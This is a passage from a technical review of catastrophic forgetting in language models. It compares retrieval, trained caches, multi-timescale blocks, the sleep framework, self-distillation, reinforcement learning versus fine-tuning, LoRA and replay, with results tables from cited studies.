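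The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared rewriting with keeping all the original records, while Zou compared it with discarding most of them. Rewriting is worse than keeping everything but much better than discarding most of the records, so it is most useful when space is short. The tasks also differed, in that a note about what someone said can remain correct unchanged, but a lesson drawn from several puzzles has to apply to the right cases.

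Zou's agent did preserve errors. In one condition, the researcher altered details in 40% of the conversation turns before each nightly update, and recall fell to 60%. Even when the correct detail also appeared in an untouched turn, the agent answered only 40% of those questions correctly, compared with 75% without the alterations. It usually ignored inserted passages of *Moby-Dick*. The experiment used one model and three sets of conversations. It suggests that rewriting can filter out obviously irrelevant text but not plausible mistakes, and that once a mistake is in the notes, it can be found only by checking the original record.

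### What lookup can replace

For separate facts, a store outside the weights can replace consolidation. A system can write a fact once and retrieve it years later without rehearsing it, provided the search can still distinguish it from similar records.

Generalising across facts is harder, as the three-weight learner's items show. A table can store item A, the input (1, 1, 0) with answer 1, and item B, the input (0, 1, 1) with answer 0, and both answers stay exact. If the answers follow a linear rule, the correct answer for (1, 2, 1), the sum of those two inputs, is 1, which the weights (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) produce. The table doesn't store that rule. Attention with A and B as its keys matches both equally well and returns 0.5, however strongly it favours better matches.

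A language model can often generalise from the records it reads, even though its weights are frozen. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of a set of simulated household tasks without memory and 90% with logs of earlier episodes in its input. With written lessons instead, it completed between 58% and 85%. Zou's agent learned, for instance, that one user never had more than 15 minutes at a time, and then had to plan new tasks to fit. In tasks unlike the original conversations, it acted on 53% of such facts, compared with 8% when it kept only the latest text. Zou suspects that it relied on general abilities from pretraining.

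This arrangement works only while those abilities are sufficient and the relevant records fit in the input. Lin and colleagues, who developed sparse memory fine-tuning, doubt that retrieval suits reasoning and coding, where it is hard to know which past episode to look up. Zhang and colleagues expect agents to eventually need abstractions, because raw records grow without limit and are hard to combine. If a skill takes more practice than a model can reread each time it acts, the model has to learn it by changing its weights, which can again overwrite what it knew.

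## What is gained by moving knowledge from a fast store into slow weights?

A language model can use anything in its current input, but it loses that information when the input ends. Moving the information into the weights makes it last and saves the model from rereading it, but can overwrite what the model already knew. Google's sleep framework tries to copy systems consolidation in a language model. It is good at taking in new facts, but most of its published results don't test whether anything survives later learning. There is clearer evidence of retention for a simpler method, which trains a model to do without an example what it can already do with one.

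### The price of keeping everything in the input

In most language models, feedforward blocks between the attention layers hold much of what the model learned in training. While the model is in use, these blocks don't store any of the information held in attention. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

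Long inputs also take up memory and slow generation, because the system has to cache a key and a value for every token. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report in *Cartridges* that a model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. When they increased the input of an 8-billion-weight model from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, the amount of text one graphics processor could generate per second fell by a factor of 77.

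Training a model to predict the wording of a text evidently does little to help it answer questions about that text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-weight model questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before training on the relevant passage and 33.5% afterwards. Methods that move knowledge out of the input therefore usually turn the text into other training material first.

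### A trained cache for each text

Eyuboglu and colleagues freeze the model and train a small cache to replace a long text. The model first generates conversations about parts of the text. Training then adjusts the cache's keys and values until the model's predictions match those it makes with the text in its input. This is distillation in which the same model is the teacher when it has the text and the student when it has only the cache.

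The conversations were essential. A cache trained only to predict the original text could reproduce it perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model answered other kinds of question badly. With a cache trained on the conversations, the model did as well as when it read the full text, using 38.6 times less memory on average. At that ratio, 84 gigabytes would shrink to about two. The method also compressed a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material, for a model that can read only about 128,000 tokens at once.

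Because the model stays frozen and each text has its own cache, learning a new text can't damage what was stored for an old one. But the model itself learns nothing, and the system has to load the right cache for each question. It can combine caches without retraining, though the store still grows with every text. This method uses fewer resources than ordinary lookup but has the same difficulty drawing general lessons from many separate records.

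### Blocks that change at different rates

Hope, the architecture in *Nested Learning*, keeps changing some of its weights while it is in use. It replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with period $C$ collects gradients for $C$ steps and then applies them all at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C \text{ steps}} \eta_t\,\nabla L_t(\theta)$$

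In an ordinary transformer, the chain has one block, which never updates after training. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a module that modifies its own weights as it processes input, but a variant keeps ordinary attention.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that updating blocks at different rates makes forgetting harder because slower blocks may still hold what an update erases from a fast one. The fast block can also recover the lost knowledge, since its starting weights are learned together with the slower blocks. Like the synapses with several timescales described earlier, the design delays damage but doesn't find weights that suit both old and new material. All the blocks also sometimes change together, as they do every 10,000 steps if their update periods are 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by an overlapping team, points to this danger and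 adds a consolidation phase before each update.

### What happens during sleep

Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method in October 2026 as a way for language models to take in new facts continuously while limiting catastrophic forgetting. The model goes to sleep whenever a fast block is due for an update. It then stops taking in new data, and the program carries out these steps:

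1. It computes the fast block's update from the collected gradients but doesn't apply it.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. It trains the new expert, with everything else frozen, so that the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
4. It applies the update to the fast block.
5. It resets any experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block, freeing them for later use, and switches on the new expert in the slower block.

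The student in step 3 already lacks the fast block's old experts, so the new expert has to make up for their loss as well as for the update.

Each block is a "mixture of experts", in which a component called a router selects which experts process each token. The new experts have few weights because each consists of two narrow tables of numbers instead of one large square one. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and the narrow side is 64 wide, an expert has about 524,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million for the square table.

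The three-weight learner illustrates the procedure. After it learns item A, the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, its fast weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The update for item B, the input (0, 1, 1) with target 0, would change them to (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) and lower the answer to A from 1 to 0.75. Before applying this update, the program trains an expert to restore the old answer to A. The smallest expert that does this is (0.125, 0.125, 0). If it is always active, the answer to B rises from 0 to 0.125, exactly as if the learner had replayed A. If a router uses the expert for A but not for B, both answers are correct, so extra weights help most when the system can identify which inputs need them.

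A real language model has no list of old items to restore, so it generates text to rehearse. Along each text $y$, the program measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. Calling this distance $D(y)$, the distillation loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{teacher}}[D(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{student}}[D(y)]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the text comes from the student. Training on the student's own text is called on-policy training. It corrects the student in the situations that its own choices lead to, which the teacher's text might never cover.

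*Language Models Need Sleep* reports that after distillation alone, the student had the knowledge but made little use of it. The method therefore adds an imitation stage that uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The student continues a text from an opening written by the teacher. It earns a higher reward if its continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and if few edits would turn one into the other.

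This combines all three kinds of consolidation. Freezing protects the old weights, the generated text acts as replay, and the new expert receives what the fast block is about to lose. The method resembles complementary learning systems less closely than the word "sleep" suggests, because the slow store gets new capacity at every transfer. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the slower one receives ten experts before its own update. In practice, the program creates the experts in advance and keeps them switched off until needed. The slowest block can't pass its experts on, so it would presumably run out of unused experts if the system ran long enough.

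### Dreaming

The second stage of sleep generates training data meant to improve the model. It builds on SEAL, a method by Zweiger and colleagues in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists some of the passage's implications, and a copy of the model trains on the list. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward for the list. In each of two rounds, the researchers generated five lists for each of 50 passages, kept the best list for each passage, and trained the model to write lists more like those.

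Training the model on passages together with implications it had practised writing worked much better than training on the passages alone. Accuracy was 39.7% with the implications it wrote before practising and 47.0% with those it wrote afterwards. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

The sleep framework produces and selects its generated texts, called "dreams", differently. While the model writes a dream, each router also switches on a random expert, which is supposed to bring in unrelated knowledge and form new combinations. The program then keeps the dreams with the highest gradient-based importance scores, plus a few random ones, and tests each by training a separate copy of the model on it. In both methods, the reward depends on a test of the new material, such as questions with known answers. Someone has to supply that test, or the model has to learn to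 write it, so the practice is not fully self-sufficient.

### Does earlier learning survive?

Two of the framework's tests directly measure how well a model retains what it learned earlier in a sequence of tasks. In the first, language models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned to sort customer requests to a bank, requests to a general assistant, and descriptions from Wikipedia into categories that arrived in stages. Hope with sleep was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, learning from examples in the input, and a method that uses an external learner to help with such examples. It also beat Hope without sleep, so the sleep phase adds something beyond blocks that update at different rates. However, the results appear only as graphs, and sleep introduces new experts and distillation together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The test also lacks a baseline network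 that is frozen after its first task. In Kim and Choi's tests, such a network did well on the same two sets of requests, so a strong score on them may not require much consolidation.

In the second test, a model learned to translate from Kalamang and Manchu into English using material in its input, either one language alone or both in sequence. When it learned both, the version that relied only on its input lost most of its gains. Hope with sleep kept much more, and with three consolidation stages it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. These results are also reported only as graphs, and two languages are a short sequence.

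With both ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges, the model forgot at least one of the languages so badly that it did worse on that language than the model that relied on its input. This is strange for Cartridges, because training a second cache cannot change the first. The researchers presumably trained a single cache on both languages, which gives up the method's main protection.

BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a very long text, offers some indirect evidence. Hope with sleep scored almost perfectly up to 10 million tokens, while two other small models with special memory modules got much worse beyond one million. All three had first been trained on this kind of task, and their scores dropped substantially without that training. The results show that a model can retain information through a great deal of later reading, but the test doesn't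 involve learning a new skill that conflicts with an old one.

### Recalling new facts

The framework's most detailed results use SEAL's SQuAD test, with the same 974 questions about 200 passages. In one version, the model learns a single passage before answering questions about it. In the other, it trains on all 200 together.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
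| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Four levels without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement. Of the 17 points that the four-level version gains on one passage, 13.2 disappear when dreaming is removed. Removing only the random experts lowers the score by 0.9 points, and removing only the gradient-based selection lowers it by 1.8.

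The sleep procedure's lead over SEAL on one passage is 2.2 points, or about 21 questions. Changing SEAL's instructions makes a bigger difference. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, accuracy was 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds of it. A well-chosen instruction can therefore match the sleep procedure on this test.

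None of these figures measures retention. The 200 passages go into a single training run and the questions cover only those passages, so the model is never tested on earlier passages after training on later ones. Zweiger and colleagues tested this for SEAL by teaching one model eight passages in succession and repeating the earlier questions after each. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this forgetting to the absence of any check on new edits, and adds one that rejects an edit or scales it down if it would do too much damage. *Language Models Need Sleep* argues that consolidating before dreaming makes the model more robust to this kind of forgetting, but doesn't report the same test on successive passages.

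The puzzle results have the same limitation. The puzzles come from ARC, a collection in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The test used eight puzzles that the model hadn't trained on, with five dreams for each. Sleep succeeded in 32 of the 40 attempts (80%) and SEAL in 29 (72.5%). The researchers chose puzzles that a model of this size could solve with suitable training, and the best hand-designed settings solved all of them. Each dream changed the model separately, so nothing learned from one puzzle had to survive the next.

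### Which part does the work?

Sleep adds weights, distils old behaviour into them and trains on generated data. Any of these could help without the others. *Language Models Need Sleep* removes the new experts and the imitation stage separately, but only on competition mathematics. These are the averages over three contests for a model with 8 billion weights:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
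| Full consolidation phase | 64.8 |
| Without new experts | 63.7 |
| Without imitation | 63.2 |
| Ordinary on-policy self-distillation | 63.0 |
| The same, with new experts | 64.0 |

The new experts add about one point to either method, and imitation adds about one and a half. These are small gains on a test of reasoning, and they are weak evidence about forgetting. The experiment that removes dreaming measures only the recall of new facts. No experiment isolates how much added weights, distillation or generated data help to retain old knowledge.

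The framework's tests also don't include replay of stored examples, which is a serious gap given how well replay works in fine-tuned language models. Computation was compared only for mathematics. For the same number of steps, ordinary fine-tuning used a quarter of the computation that sleep did, but it needed between 3.6 and 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores. A more informative experiment would repeat the two-language test with new experts but no distillation, with distillation but no new experts, and with stored examples replayed for the same amount of computation.

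### Learning to do without the example

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) moved knowledge from a model's input into its weights without adding parameters or a sleep phase. Each training example pairs a question with a demonstration of a good answer. The student is the model given only the question, and the teacher is nearly the same model given the demonstration too. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that answer.

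Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the demonstration word for word, including its style and length. Here the teacher answers in its own way and uses the demonstration only as a guide. Where the demonstration doesn't change the teacher's predictions, training has little to correct. In a test on using software tools, the model solved 42% of tasks by itself and all of them with a demonstration in its input. The teacher's predictions were also closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned model's were (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

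The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills separately and checked it on six general tests, including instruction following, programming and common-sense reasoning. Before this training, it averaged 65.5%.

| Skill | New skill, fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | General tests, fine-tuning | General tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
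| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than fine-tuning did, and the average score barely fell. Instruction following fell more than the average, from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training. Fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to repair a fine-tuned model by distilling the original model's behaviour on general prompts back into it, which is close to self-generated replay in a separate phase. This raised the average on the general tests to between 60.2% and 63.7%, still lower than when self-distillation was used during the learning itself. When one model learned all three skills in sequence, self-distillation kept the earlier ones, while with fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

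Self-distillation can also teach facts. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in training. After training on the articles' text, the model answered 9% of questions with every detail correct. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%, close to the 91% the model reached with the right article in its input. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. But the teacher in self-distillation had both the article and a worked answer written by GPT-5. When the teacher had only the article, self-distillation reached 75%.

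The transfer works only if the model can already make good use of its input. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but it scored four points higher than fine-tuning with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. It also takes about four times as long as fine-tuning. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it has been given no text. It is also hard to use the method to teach a very different way of answering, such as writing out long reasoning.

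There is also evidence that self-distillation can make a model generalize less well. *Language Models Need Sleep* cites work by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues (2026) in which giving the teacher detailed solutions to mathematics problems made the student express less uncertainty while reasoning, and its performance on unfamiliar problems fell by as much as 40%. To address this, the sleep framework puts new knowledge into fresh weights before any further self-training, on the view that forgetting comes mainly from a lack of capacity. Shenfeld and colleagues' model learned three skills without any fresh weights, so capacity was not the limit there. Fresh weights may become necessary over a much longer sequence of skills, but neither team has tested one.

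## When does a network keep old knowledge with no special mechanism?

A network can keep old knowledge without replay or any later processing if new learning hardly changes the weights that store it, or hardly changes the network's outputs. Separate weights, sparse codes, broad pretraining and reinforcement learning can all achieve this, though each has drawbacks. Some knowledge that seems lost is also still there but hard to retrieve. But models that simply keep training on new facts, or have facts edited one after another, can still lose nearly everything they learned just before.

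### Separate or frozen weights

In 2016 Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind described progressive networks, in which every new task gets its own column of units. Training never changes the earlier columns, so the network cannot forget the earlier tasks. The new column receives the earlier columns' outputs through extra connections, which lets it reuse old features. But because each new column needs connections from all the earlier ones, the total number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Someone also has to specify which column to use.

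PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2017, fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After the network learns a task, the program removes the smallest of the weights it has just trained, briefly retrains the rest to make up for the loss, and freezes them. The next task uses the freed weights. If each task keeps half of what is available, the eleventh task can use only about 0.1% of the network. Pruning and freezing weights after each task counts as consolidation, which progressive networks come closer to avoiding.

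Pretrained networks have made freezing much more useful. In 2022 Paul Janson and colleagues froze an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and stored the average of its internal features for each new category. It classified a new image by finding the nearest average. On CIFAR-100, with the hundred categories arriving in ten stages, this method reached 88.5% accuracy. The networks that Cho and colleagues trained without pretraining stayed below 80% accuracy, even when they stored 80% of their data. An average doesn't depend on the order in which examples arrive, so learning later categories doesn't damage what was stored for earlier ones.

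Fixed features can't adapt if they fail to separate the new categories. This may be why Kim and Choi's frozen baseline trailed DeltaHippo by ten points on TACRED.

### Codes that barely overlap

Interference in the three-weight learner depends on how much two inputs overlap, and a network can reduce the overlap by keeping most units silent. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each item activates a random 20. Two items then share 0.4 active units on average, and about two-thirds of pairs share none. Fitting a new item shifts the answer to an old one by the error on the new item times the fraction of its active units that the two share, which is 2% on average. If each item activated 500 units, the average fraction would be 50%.

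French reduced forgetting in 1991 by training networks to strengthen their few most active hidden units and weaken the others. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smells. About 50 types of input signal spread out to some 2,000 cells, of which only around 5% respond to any one smell. Saket Navlakha and colleagues built an artificial learner with this arrangement. It changes only the connections between the active cells and the output for the current category.

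The 2% figure assumes random codes. When similar inputs get similar codes, as in the fly, the items most likely to be confused still share units. Giving them unrelated codes reduces this overlap but makes the network generalise poorly, according to complementary learning systems theory. A sparse layer also has to be wide.

### Size and pretraining

Large pretrained networks may get some of this separation without a special mechanism. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found that pretrained image and language networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with network size and the amount of pretraining data. In the larger networks, the internal representations of different categories were also closer to right angles, the condition under which new learning doesn't interfere with old learning in a linear learner.

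Yun Luo and colleagues, however, reported in 2023 that forgetting got worse as language models grew from about 1 to 7 billion weights. The larger models began with higher scores and so had more to lose, which may partly explain this. Spare capacity probably matters more than size, since Marek and colleagues found that small, heavily trained models forgot more because they had little spare capacity left.

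Pretraining also mixes subjects instead of teaching them in sequence, because developers normally shuffle all the text together. The broad knowledge that later resists forgetting therefore comes from interleaving on an enormous scale. A model that relies on this knowledge needs all that training in advance, and anything it learns afterwards is less protected.

### Learning from the model's own answers

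The most surprising evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies answers that someone else has written. GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and on a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning.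 They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops in those scores.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned on correct answers from a much larger model. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop on tasks other than the target, so a negative loss is an improvement.

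| Target skill | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss, fine-tuning | Gain, GRPO | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Neither method replayed old material. GRPO included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty.

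Training seems to cause less forgetting when the answers come from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four training methods on the chemistry questions, using either the model's own answers or outside answers, each with and without wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used the model's own answers forgot little, and the two that used outside answers forgot much more, with or without negative examples. The answers also have to stay up to date. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers the models had written before training, forgetting was still severe. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting. This takes much less computation than generating answers at every step.

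### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training shifts a model's outputs. They trained a small network to classify digits and items of clothing, then trained it only to say whether a digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to odd digits. Rewarding every even answer can remove the odd ones and keep "4" and "8" in the same proportion, at about 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence of these new probabilities from the old ones is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Supervised training that always uses the label "8" also teaches a correct answer, but the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

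Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards provably ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. In the digit test, the shift in outputs on the new task predicted how much the network forgot on the clothing task with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The size of the weight changes gave an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the hidden units gave 0.52 to 0.55. The proof measures the divergence from the new model to the old one, while the best predictor measures it from old to new. In the digit test, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

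The strongest test used correct supervised labels chosen to change the network as little as possible. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning has no special ability to preserve knowledge. It tends to find a solution close to the original network, and supervised training can do the same with the right labels.

The link between output shift and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71, while Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. The outputs of one of their models shifted less when it was trained on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions than when it was trained on outside answers (3.0 against 9.2), yet it lost more on other tasks (14.0 points against 11.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two training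 runs that drifted by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092, on a different measure) but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance, so forgetting depends on where the shift happens as well as its size.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to a likely cause. Outside answers contain many tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model, while the model's own answers contain hardly any. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests. This fits the three-weight learner, in which interference requires both a large error and an overlap. The contradiction need not be factual. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that entirely correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

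*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives another theoretical account, which treats old and new behaviour as two separate peaks in a model's output distribution. Supervised training on new data alone eventually moves all the probability to the new peak. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the old peak keeps probability λ. Reinforcement learning barely disturbs an old peak that is far from the new one, but this result assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, so it doesn't show that a reward for the new task alone would preserve that behaviour.

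### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are already good, because it gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, models trained with reinforcement learning began to forget too when the new behaviour was far from anything they did at the start.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because pretraining had probably included similar material. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five recent tasks in turn. The tasks involved images, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, and the original model did poorly on them. With GSPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, the model's scores averaged 70.1% just after it learned each task and 55.9% at the end of the sequence,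 a substantial loss of 14 points. Fine-tuning lost more, falling from 62.8% to 40.3%.

Their diagnosis also limits when the rule about output shifts applies. They prove that a small shift on an old task's questions guarantees a small loss on that task, but that a small shift on the new task's questions guarantees this only if the tasks are similar. Across three model sizes, penalizing shifts on the new task made the models learn less without reliably reducing forgetting.

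A form of weight protection did help. Luo and colleagues recorded which weights had moved most during each task and penalised later changes to them. The model then learned almost as well (69.7%) and finished at 67.3%. Penalising changes to the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. By the removal test, this model needed a consolidation-like mechanism once the sequence was long and unfamiliar enough.

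A model can forget even while it trains on a single, fixed set of problems. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's accuracy on each problem had fallen below its best so far. For a model with 8 billion weights learning competition mathematics, the average gap at the end of training was 17.5 points, but the overall score had risen, which would have hidden the loss.

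This happens because the model's progress changes what it trains on. If it solves a problem in every attempt, GRPO has nothing to compare, so the problem drops out of training until the model starts to fail it. To isolate the effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from such runs and fine-tuned fresh models on them, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. For one model learning to program, the gap was 12.4 points in that order and 4.3 after shuffling. Dropped problems can't fully explain the forgetting, because similar forgetting occurred when the training set kept the problems that the model always solved.

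Replaying past successes reduced the 17.5-point gap to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. On a set of arithmetic puzzles written in letters, ordinary training stalled at 31.8% because the model had stopped producing correct answers it could learn from. With replay, it reached 58.6%. On-policy learning reduces the need for replay in a short run on one new skill, but in a long run, learning can stall without replay.

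### Does LoRA forget less or learn less?

LoRA keeps a layer's original table of weights, W, fixed and trains two narrow tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side of B and A is 16, the two new tables together contain less than 1% as many numbers as W.

The addition acts on every input, including old ones, so it can change any of the model's behaviour even though the old weights haven't changed. Detaching it restores the original model exactly but removes the new skill. A system can keep one addition per task and switch between them. This prevents forgetting in the same way as separate columns, and it also requires something to choose the right one.

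The title of a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, is the usual summary. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics. The model generally learned more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, but it also lost more of its other abilities. Much of this difference reflects a trade-off between learning and forgetting, since a model that changes less will usually forget less. In some cases, however, particularly when the model learned to follow programming instructions, it forgot less with LoRA at a similar level of skill.

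In other studies, LoRA did not always learn less or forget less than full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it covers all the layers and uses a higher learning rate. Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can add strong new directions to a model's weights that full fine-tuning doesn't produce, and that these directions cause forgetting and build up over a sequence of tasks. LoRA also gave little or no protection against forgetting in the experiments by Marek and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues described earlier.

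LoRA limits how a model can change, and the effect depends on whether the new material fits within that limit. A few hundred examples of a new format may fit easily, but a large body of new facts may not, in which case the model either learns slowly or distorts the few directions in which it can change. Forgetting can be compared fairly only between models that have learned the new task equally well, and many studies don't make that comparison.

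### Lost or out of reach?

A model that answers a question wrongly may still store the correct answer. Junhao Zheng and colleagues called this "spurious forgetting" in a 2025 paper. They taught a language model facts about invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When it began learning about new people, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

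To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the earlier people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to about 96%. The retraining contained nothing about the people in the test, so the facts about them must have survived. The model had lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the link between this kind of question and the stored facts. Freezing the model's lowest layers during new learning prevented part of the drop in accuracy but left fewer weights for the new material.

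Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used a different test, based on the old idea of measuring savings. It involved a model with 1.5 billion weights and invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact, one version of the model learned it, a second saw the same name and answer but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on about 3,000 other facts without rehearsal, and Zhou measured how quickly each learned the original fact.

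The model needed about 0.7 fewer training steps to relearn a fact than to learn one when it had previously seen only the words. Learning a new fact took just under four steps, so the saving was about 18%. Earlier training on the wrong answer gave no advantage, which suggests that the saving came from the fact itself and not from practice with that kind of question. The model had only partly forgotten the facts when it was tested, so some of the saving may reflect what it still retained. But it also improved faster relative to its own starting point.

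The two tests support different conclusions. If practice on other facts brings a fact back, the model still had it. If the model needs to see the fact again but learns it a little faster, some trace remains, though perhaps not enough to give the answer. With an 18% saving, most of the training still has to be repeated. The experiments also disrupted different kinds of learning. Zheng and colleagues' model had learned its facts thoroughly before it learned to answer questions, and the new training mainly disturbed the question answering. Zhou trained a model on one set of facts and then on another. The share of forgetting that is only loss of access therefore depends on how the model acquired the knowledge, and neither study gives a general figure.

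### What continued training destroys

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied knowledge that a model acquires just by continuing to train on text. They gave invented names to about a thousand real concepts and taught the concepts' properties and relations to models with up to 8 billion weights. Then they trained the models on unrelated biographies and measured how much the score for each correct answer fell.

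Concepts that had gained most in the first stage also lost most in the second. In GPT-2 Large, an older model with about 0.7 billion weights, the best-learned fifth reached an average score of 21.3 and then dropped by 21.0. Strong initial learning gave these concepts little protection, but the result doesn't show that learning something well makes it fragile. The gain is the score after learning minus the score before it, and the loss is the score after learning minus the score after the biographies. Both calculations start from the score after learning, so a concept with a high score at that point will tend to have a large gain and a large loss.

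In a second test, GPT-2 Large learned recent real-world facts and then trained on the biographies. Without replay, it answered questions about those facts correctly only 1.9% of the time. Yao and colleagues then replayed the training examples for some of the old concepts, chosen either at random or by the structure of each concept's "circuit", the part of the network most responsible for answering questions about it. The model had tended to forget more about concepts with denser circuits.

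| Share of old concepts replayed | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, chosen by circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Replaying a random 10% of the concepts can directly account for only about ten points of the 59-point rise in accuracy, so most of the benefit must have reached concepts that the model did not replay. As in Zheng and colleagues' recovery experiment, this suggests that much of the loss was a loss of access to knowledge the model still held. In a multiple-choice version with four options, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 40.0%, so the model could still pick some correct answers that it could no longer produce unaided. Even so, a model that answers only one question in fifty correctly has failed for practical purposes, and replay was needed to prevent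 that here.

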